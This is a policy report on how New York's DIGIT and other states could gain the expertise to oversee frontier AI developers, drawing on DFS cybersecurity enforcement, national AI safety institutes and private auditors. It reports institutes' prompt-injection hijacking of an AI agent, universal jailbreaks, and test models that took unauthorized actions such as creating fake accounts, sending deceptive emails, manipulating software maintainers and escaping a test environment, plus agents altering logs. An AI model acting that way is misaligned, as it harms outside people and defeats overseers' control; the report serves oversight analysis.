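The rule requires each firm to assess its own risks and build a security program around them. Among other measures, a firm must have a chief information security officer, test its defenses, limit who can reach sensitive data and have a plan for incidents. Slides by Herring (2022) explain two duties that matter for AI. Every year the board's chair or a senior officer must sign a statement that the firm complied, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. The firm must also report a serious incident within 72 hours.

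The RAISE Act sets the same time limit, but Part 500's can start later. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* explains that under Part 500 the time runs from when the firm determines that an incident has occurred. Under the RAISE Act, it starts once an AI developer has good reason to believe one has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision.

The rule had no specialist division behind it for its first two years. DFS created one in May 2019 to enforce the regulation, advise on examinations and investigate incidents, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Creates New Cybersecurity Division* (2019). DFS chose a lawyer to run it, as it later did for the RAISE Act, but this lawyer, Justin Herring, had relevant experience. He had led the cybercrime unit of a federal prosecutor's office and handled the first prosecution of a ransomware ring that extorted companies. Herring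 left in 2023 to join the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), whose announcement mentioned the value of having been "behind the scenes as a regulator".

The division's specialists advise the examiners who inspect firms, and DFS investigators review incident notices together with the examination teams. A DFS memorandum mentions about 1,000 notices. Examiners also find incidents that firms don't report. In 2020 they discovered that Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine lender, had never reported a data breach from the year before. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty. DIGIT has no stated power to examine AI developers in this way.

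Penalties can take years to secure. Eight auto insurers agreed to pay $19 million in October 2025 over failures during attacks in 2021, according to Appel (2025).

### The Twitter investigation

DFS can also move quickly. On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, several cryptocurrency companies and other well-known users, and stole more than $118,000 by posting promises to double any bitcoin people sent. The governor asked DFS to investigate, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). DFS ran the investigation itself and published its report on October 14, three months after the hack.

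DFS didn't regulate Twitter, although it regulated some of the cryptocurrency companies. Twitter said it had cooperated, according to ITPro's *New York finance watchdog says Twitter hack proves social media should be*. It is less clear how far DFS would have got with a company that refused to cooperate.

Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*, summarizes the findings, which were damning and fairly simple. The hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and got four of them to reveal their login details. As employees entered their details on a fake site, the hackers typed them into the real one, and some employees then approved the security prompts that followed. Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time, and its access controls and security monitoring fell short of what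 Part 500 requires.

Part 500 made this investigation much easier because DFS could compare what Twitter had done with a list of measures that thousands of firms already had to take. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such list to help them decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen how its agents would behave. DFS also saw the limits of its own expertise and recommended that the largest social media companies answer to a regulator with deep knowledge of technology, cybersecurity and disinformation, either a new agency or part of an existing one.

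### How well has DFS kept up with a new industry?

DFS has a weaker record on cryptocurrency. Since 2015, companies have needed a DFS license called a BitLicense to do cryptocurrency business in New York. Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator ‘needs to do more’* reports that an audit published by the state comptroller in January 2024 found "limited assurance" that DFS was overseeing the licenses adequately. Some applicants had not completed the steps for a background check. The auditors also found missing financial information and companies that weren't complying properly with the cybersecurity rules, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024).

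DFS replied that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had found many of them itself. The comptroller answered that several remained. The state attorney general's office also had doubts and had sought more power over the industry.

Staffing explains at least part of this. When Adrienne Harris took over DFS in 2021, six years after the licenses began, the cryptocurrency unit had only a handful of employees. By January 2024 it had more than 60, according to Harris (2024), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*. Between those dates, the Legislature fully funded the department for the first time and let it charge cryptocurrency companies for their supervision. Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*, described "alarming holes in staffing" from earlier years and said the department was still under-resourced,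 even after hiring 548 people since January 2022.

The growth of the cryptocurrency unit is good news for DIGIT, because DFS recruited dozens of specialists in about two years in a field where private companies paid well. The 2022 crash in cryptocurrency prices probably helped by putting many such specialists out of work, and many of the skills the unit needed, such as tracing money laundering, were common in banking. DIGIT can't count on either advantage, but the law provides for a fee from the start, which the cryptocurrency unit lacked for years.

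### What can DIGIT borrow from its neighbors?

Soon after the RAISE Act was first signed, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) predicted that developers would face examinations as intense as those under Part 500. The final act doesn't give DIGIT the power to conduct such examinations, but some of DFS's methods don't depend on them. For example, DIGIT could try to use its rulemaking power to require a senior officer to certify each year that the company had followed its framework, and to keep the evidence. An officer who has to sign is likely to ask more questions first.

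DIGIT could also borrow cyber specialists from DFS, who are already learning about frontier models as a threat to the firms DFS regulates. In May 2026 the department advised banks and insurers on how to prepare for attacks that use these models, and examiners will probably ask what the firms did about it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026) described DIGIT as a stand-alone office that DFS would support, and lending it specialists would be one way to do so.

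Those specialists could help more than one might expect, because much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face case was ordinary network security:

| Question after an AI incident | Could a cyber examiner answer it? |
|---|---|
| Could the test environment reach the internet? | Yes, by checking how the company separated its networks |
| Did staff act properly on early alerts? | Mostly, by comparing their actions with the company's incident plan |
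| Who could copy the model's weights? | Yes, from access rights and logs |
| Had agents altered the logs? | Partly; an examiner could check for tampering but might need help to follow what the agents were doing |
| Did the model try to deceive its developer? | No, this takes someone who can interpret a model's reasoning |
| Did the safety tests show everything the model could do? | No, and AI researchers disagree about how to find out |

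A cybersecurity examiner looks for controls that the profession already agrees on. If a bank doesn't require a second proof of identity at login, the examiner can report that without predicting whether anyone will break in. There are no such agreed controls for dangerous behavior in AI models, so a developer could run every test it had promised, and an officer could certify this in good faith, without anyone noticing that the model was dangerous.

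DFS supervises more than 3,000 financial institutions, so it needs standard questions that an examiner can ask hundreds of times. DIGIT can tailor its questions to each developer because there are only a handful.

DIGIT should be careful about writing specific tests into its rules. DFS amended Part 500 in 2023 and took until November 2025 to phase in all the changes. On that timetable, an AI test could be obsolete before developers had to use it. DIGIT could put lasting duties, such as keeping logs and explaining how each test works, in its rules and recommend specific tests in guidance that it revises as methods improve.

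## What have the national AI safety institutes needed to do this work?

Britain built one of the world's leading AI testing teams from almost nothing in under three years. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. When the investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the department that housed it had one full-time researcher working on frontier models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. By 2026 it had more than 100, according to DSIT, Britain's science and technology department.

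Money and an exception on pay helped, and so did the choice of leaders. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister. Specialists who joined could expect to work for someone who understood their field. A governor could get some of the same benefit by appointing one such leader, but New York's first two appointments under the RAISE Act were both lawyers.

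Britain gave its institute no power over the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the government set up the institute to monitor risks but, unlike the European Union, chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models. A new government promised in 2024 to fill that gap but had not done so a year later. In October 2026, ministers announced plans to adjust legislation and improve the response to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

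### How do the three national bodies compare?

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than the British institute but less experience of testing models. CAISI, the American center, has a smaller budget than the British institute and weaker legal powers than the AI Office.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Probably a few dozen, judging by its budget | More than 125 in all (2025), including lawyers and economists |
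| Money | £66 million a year (2026) | $10 million from Congress (fiscal 2026), plus part of a federal loan | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) |
| Power over developers | None | None | Since August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release | Compulsory for models on the EU market |

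The British institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.

The $10 million that Congress gives CAISI is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The loan brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, the same as the middle estimate for a DIGIT post. At that rate, the money from Congress would pay for 28 specialists and nothing else. A 20-person technical office in New York would cost $7 million a year, or 70% of what Congress gives CAISI.

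IFP estimated in May 2026 that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. Most of the larger sum would go on people, and only about $6 million on computing. IFP also expects a test to run for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, since tests often become too easy for new models within a year or two, so even $84 million may be too low.

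Congress has been slow to provide more. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many top technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that proposal too.

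### What access do they get?

In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other federal agencies can take part and some testing can happen in classified facilities, but no state has a right to comparable access, expertise or facilities.

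But the companies can refuse. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order on frontier AI and cybersecurity President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The order led to a voluntary framework, which the White House discussed with the leading companies in August and doesn't plan to publish. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

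OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a review of this kind would probably have missed it. The summaries of internal use that states receive might at least mention such a model.

Like any foreign institute that relies on American companies for access, Britain's depends on the US government's decisions as well as the companies' goodwill. On June 12 the US government blocked non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The British institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the restriction didn't shut it out for long, if at all.

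The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. It can ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the Commission's AI Office doesn't need to employ every specialist. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks.

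The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

The law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an internal research model. The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. Four months is too short to learn whether the AI Office can use its powers well against a company that resists.

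American states could still follow the EU now by asking developers for their safety documents. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, as well as a report on each covered model before putting it on the market. If OpenAI has already prepared an unredacted framework for the AI Office, sending a copy to New York's DIGIT would take little extra work. DIGIT could request a copy even before it settles whether it has the authority to require one.

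### What have their tests found, and did anyone act on it?

In 2025, CAISI's engineers tried to break into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on its user's behalf. They found two security flaws that at first seemed harmless because of OpenAI's other defenses. The engineers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text gives the agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and an attacker could use it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

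The British institute concentrated on the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic also let both institutes attack its safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's refusals on almost any forbidden subject, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defenses instead of just blocking that method.

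So companies change things when skilled outsiders find a specific fault. But these accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to describe problems they fixed than problems they left alone. The institutes' work on safeguards at least suggests that continued effort helps. British testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

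CAISI's September 2025 evaluation had a different purpose, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek had already released the weights and could not have fixed the copies people had downloaded, so the results were mainly useful to anyone choosing a model, such as a state agency buying software.

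A national institute also has to choose what to evaluate, and CAISI's official aims could influence that choice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, says these aims include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. A center with such aims may be more eager to publish the faults of a Chinese model than those of an American one, though that doesn't make the DeepSeek figures wrong.

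Some test results show the tester's limits as well as the model's behavior. Nolan reports that when the British institute's cyber tests reached real targets in July 2026, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake GitHub accounts, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute has since been building new network controls and real-time monitoring, but even its researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the test environment.

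Building a good test takes time even with a private partner. In February 2025, CAISI and Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, announced a partnership. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

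Nobody has yet reported a developer changing a model because of DualChem, which is only a few weeks old. The partnership also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A state should avoid such a conflict or at least disclose it.

The British institute warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate a model's ability to hack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A state official who reads a reassuring result from any institute should therefore ask how much computing power the testers used.

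### Should states leave this to Washington?

Some people think these national bodies make state oversight unnecessary, or even harmful. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should preempt state regulation of frontier models. He argued that state officials "lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence about national security matters" that federal officials have. He wanted Congress to give CAISI and its parent, NIST, more authority and money to oversee frontier safety (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

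A 2026 opinion article on Fox News similarly argued that preventing the worst harms requires "the technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government possesses", and that states acting alone can often do little except hold companies liable afterward. It supported having the federal government test the most powerful models while states protect consumers and civil rights.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, relies more on the Constitution than on expertise. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he argues that AI's threats to national security put frontier regulation "squarely and exclusively in the authority of the national government". His example is biological weapons, which AI has made easier to create while defenses have lagged. In his view, Congress's failure to act on such a problem doesn't entitle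 a state to step in. A large state would also be imposing its choices on people elsewhere who can't vote there, because a developer can't afford to train one model for California and another for everyone else.

Members of Congress who want a federal system disagree about which officials should run it. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in August 2026 that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the National Security Agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked the White House to let CAISI keep doing and publishing its own work.

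Access to classified information matters for some tests, above all those involving nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign government is trying to steal a developer's weights, which would affect how much security the developer needs.

But much of the work doesn't depend on classified information. NIST says CAISI's mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations". Finding a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent took clever security engineers. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's records, not from government intelligence.

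Frazier's point about training applies poorly to the current state acts, because a company can publish documents and report incidents in much the same way for three states. The objection would be stronger if a state tried to stop a release or order a halt (level 5), because a developer couldn't easily comply in just one state.

CSIS, a Washington research organization, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to the industry's own practice had passed. It argued that Congress should learn from these state experiments instead of treating them as obstacles.

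### Can the federal center carry the whole load?

Anyone who wants states to leave the checking of frontier AI developers to the federal government has to show that it will do the work. Turnover at the top of CAISI makes that difficult. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has been filling in since then.

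The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Later that month, Budd cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. But CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so CAISI hasn't stopped publishing altogether.

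The administration then planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear politicians could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

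British politicians could also put pressure on their institute, since it is part of the government. State offices are vulnerable too, since DIGIT's assistant directors lack job security. But having both DIGIT and CAISI makes it harder for one politician to suppress an awkward finding, because a president can't dismiss DIGIT's staff and a governor can't silence CAISI.

Federal agencies don't always share their expertise with other agencies that need it, let alone with states. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected organizations in April 2026, even though CISA's job is to protect critical infrastructure.

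Nolan reports that in August 2026, after the White House kept its framework secret, even Thierer criticized how the administration was handling its new role, calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He objected to the secrecy and burden but had not changed his mind about the states. Still, his criticism shows how much the federal argument depends on what kind of federal system emerges.

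The strongest reply is that no federal law yet requires developers to submit to CAISI testing. If Congress gave CAISI a steady budget, the power to compel access to internal models and a duty to publish, the case for state testing would be much weaker. Until then, CAISI's greater expertise is a good reason for states to ask it for help, but not to stop collecting incident reports that no federal law requires.

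### What evidence would settle it?

States and CAISI could test the claim about expertise. Once New York begins receiving reports, DIGIT could assess each serious incident and ask CAISI to assess the same records separately. If federal reviewers often reached a different conclusion because of classified information, Thierer would be largely right about incidents. If they differed mainly because they had better engineers, states could narrow the gap by hiring better engineers themselves. If both reached the same conclusion, one of the two reviews would be redundant and could probably stop.

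It would also help to know how voluntary access works when a company has something to lose. Developers' willingness to hand over models with weakened safeguards is encouraging, but a harder test would be whether they let CAISI examine a research model after an embarrassing incident, and whether CAISI published a critical finding about a company the White House favored. The case for separate state powers would be weaker if both happened over several years, and stronger if a developer refused access even once and faced no consequences.

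The EU may provide the most useful comparison, because its AI Office can compel access while CAISI and the British institute rely on voluntary access. If the AI Office uses its powers to find serious problems that the other two missed, compulsory access matters a great deal. Skill and good relations matter more than the law if the office spends a year negotiating over documents while the voluntary institutes keep finding flaws.

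### Can states use the institutes' results?

A state can use anything the institutes publish. For example, California could read the DeepSeek evaluation before letting its agencies install a Chinese model. DIGIT's staff could run tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software for evaluating AI models, instead of building their own software. Inspect is widely used in the field, so a contractor or new recruit may already know it.

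A regulator can't rely entirely on published results, because they may describe an older version of the model and often leave out the details a state would need to check them. DualChem's makers keep its questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. A state would therefore have to ask Scale or CAISI to run the test.

Confidential results are harder for states to get. The institutes received their access under agreements with developers, who would expect them to protect trade secrets. NIST names federal departments and the intelligence agencies as partners in CAISI's evaluations, but no states. The June order promotes state and local authorities' access to AI-based defensive tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), but those tools would help a state protect its own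 computers rather than oversee a developer.

No state legislature can order a federal or British body to share its findings, even if the state offers its own incident reports in exchange. A formal agreement would have to specify who may read the findings, how quickly CAISI must answer an urgent question and whether the developer has to consent. The permanent federal-state working group that Thierer proposes under NIST would be a natural place to negotiate such an agreement, though Thierer meant it for matters that Congress leaves to the states.

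The British institute already briefs allied governments. It could presumably brief California or New York too, if the developers agreed. States often sign nonbinding memorandums with foreign governments, but a binding agreement could require Congress's consent under the Constitution.

It may be easier to get the findings from the developers. When an institute tests a model, it normally tells the company what it found. DIGIT could try to write a rule requiring large developers to pass on any unclassified findings they receive from a government tester and report what they changed. A developer might object that its agreement with the institute forbids this, so the rule would need to allow for that. With such a rule, one security engineer at DIGIT could learn from the work of more than 100 British specialists without asking the British government for the findings.

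## Can private auditors supply the skill that states lack?

A state that can't hire enough specialists could require AI companies to hire outside auditors. Evaluators such as METR already do this kind of work. But a state with no specialists of its own would struggle to tell a careful audit from a careless one, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the company.

Illinois requires audits but lets the developer choose the auditor. California will vouch for auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. A New York bill would have the state license auditors.

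### Illinois: compulsory audits by an auditor the developer picks

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice.

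Under the main independence rules in the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But a developer may replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one the following year. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently qualify by hiring a few specialists on contract.

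The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a chance to run the model.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries about internal use and honest statements. Since a developer writes its own framework, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises, and has no duty to judge whether they were good enough. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, and the act doesn't expressly require an auditor who finds an unreported incident to tell the state.

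Illinois won't receive the auditor's full report, though some accounts of the law say it will. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. Both offices can also ask for access to the report, but that access is also "with redactions." The disagreement may come from the public-records clause, which exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from disclosure. That clause would cover an unredacted copy obtained by subpoena, but it doesn't entitle the state to one.

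The act also sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so Illinois may not see its first report until well into 2028 or later. The act sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first skipped audit, but none for an auditor who does a poor job.

### California: approved verifiers that nobody has to hire

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The verification organizations assess how dangerous a model is, while the registered auditors check whether a company is obeying state law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

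An applicant for designation as a verifier must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires GovOps to consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates". GovOps must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for example after a security lapse or a misleading report.

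SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from a model, its audit under a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. When a developer does hire a verifier, their contract determines what the verifier sees.

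The state then receives almost no information about the developer. Verifiers must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, but only about their own methods, funding and governance. A verifier could find a serious weakness in a model and comply with SB 813 without telling any official.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill had "few objective minimum qualifications" for verifiers. The criticism is fair because the statute lists factors for GovOps to consider but lets the agency decide how much of each is enough. GovOps must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but their employers will be the verifiers' customers.

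The statute gave GovOps until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027, and set a deadline of December 1, 2027 for work on the registry.

### What California's November report recommends

The same order told GovOps to examine four further ideas:

- placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories;
- having the companies' safety documents independently verified;
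- requiring a kill switch that verifiers would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

GovOps's 85-page report came out on November 18.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a recommendation that independent verifiers be required to test models at every stage of training, development and deployment. To check a model during training, verifiers would need to work in the laboratory or connect directly to its systems. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or expertise. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports a further recommendation that officials consider choosing the companies' verifiers themselves.

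Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down. If a developer refused to contain a dangerous model, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Developers would also have to report more kinds of incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

These proposals would give California's own officials much more technical work. The September order had raised the possibility of letting verifiers decide which standards were adequate for checking a company's documents. The November report recommends that the state set baseline standards, which would protect better against lenient verifiers but would require people who can write those standards. Ordering a shutdown requires someone who can recognize an emergency from incomplete evidence and then confirm that the model has stopped (level 5). Of the reported recommendations,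 funding CalCompute would add capacity most directly, but its main users would be outside researchers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concluded that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Its contributor notes show how small the field is. One member of the writing group now works at Cal OES, which is encouraging for the state. Another, Tino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

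Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Until they pass one, hiring a verifier remains optional.

### New York: a proposal for licensed examiners

A New York Senate bill, S10731, nicknamed the RAISE Act 2.0, would have state-licensed examiners check developers. If it doesn't pass before the Legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

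Licensing would give New York a way to keep bad examiners out of the market, which Illinois lacks. But licensing alone wouldn't make examiners independent, because a developer that could choose among several licensed examiners could still choose the most lenient. DIGIT would get far more from the arrangement if it assigned the examiners and received their full reports.

| | Illinois, from 2028 | California's current law | California's November proposals |
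|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, at every stage |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | GovOps | The state, by license |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What does the auditor see? | All reasonably necessary materials | Whatever the developer agrees to | Models in training, development and use |
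| What reaches the state? | A redacted report | A report on the auditor's own methods | For legislators to decide |

### How many qualified auditors are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can audit frontier AI developers, partly because AI auditing has no standard qualification. The organizations that have done the most relevant work are small. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research each had a few dozen employees at most in 2025. The large accounting firms have plenty of auditors but few people who have tested a frontier model.

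Nearly all of them have some connection to the companies:

| Evaluator | Relevant work | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Measures what AI agents can do and reviews companies' risk reports | Doesn't charge developers, but depends on them for access and has used free credits |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models scheme against their developers | Has tested unreleased models for developers and done joint research with OpenAI |
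| Redwood Research | Studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy | Has done joint research with Anthropic |
| Irregular | Tests how well models can hack | Developers are its customers |
| Scale AI | Builds tests and training data | Meta owns 49% |
| Deloitte and PwC | Audit company accounts and controls | Deloitte is a major customer of Anthropic, and PwC resells OpenAI's products |

Illinois's rule against financial interests would probably bar Scale from auditing Meta. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule would stop PwC from auditing OpenAI.

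METR had six people working in Anthropic's offices in October. As a rough estimate, if each of ten developers needed a team of that size for three months a year, the audits would take 15 person-years of work annually. At $350,000 per specialist per year, that would cost about $5 million, which the companies could easily afford. But the duty in Illinois begins on the same day for all existing large developers, and if all ten started their audits at once, they would need 60 people. California's proposal for continuous verification would need that many all year round.

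Demand for private auditors is already rising. On December 3, 2026, the White House published a pledge by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge could help Illinois by giving auditors a year's practice before the state's audits begin, but it could also tie the best evaluators to particular companies before any state has a say in who audits whom.

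In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that compulsory audits were premature because the field lacked standards and qualified people, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Their argument is strongest for tests of what a model can do, since experts still disagree about how to run them. It is much weaker for an audit like Illinois's, which checks whether a company ran the tests it promised and restricted access to its weights as it said it would. That work is close to what security auditors already do.

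### What happens when the audited company pays?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to be audited every year. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors from a regulator-approved list, much as a California developer will be able to choose a verifier. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a randomized experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

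They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a friendly one.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant couldn't withhold payment.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterward.
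4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and some of the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

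The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all the changes together. It does rule out lack of skill as the explanation for false reports, because some of the same firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported far more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. Gujarat's auditors also held certificates of competence, which is a reason to doubt that certification alone will produce honest audits.

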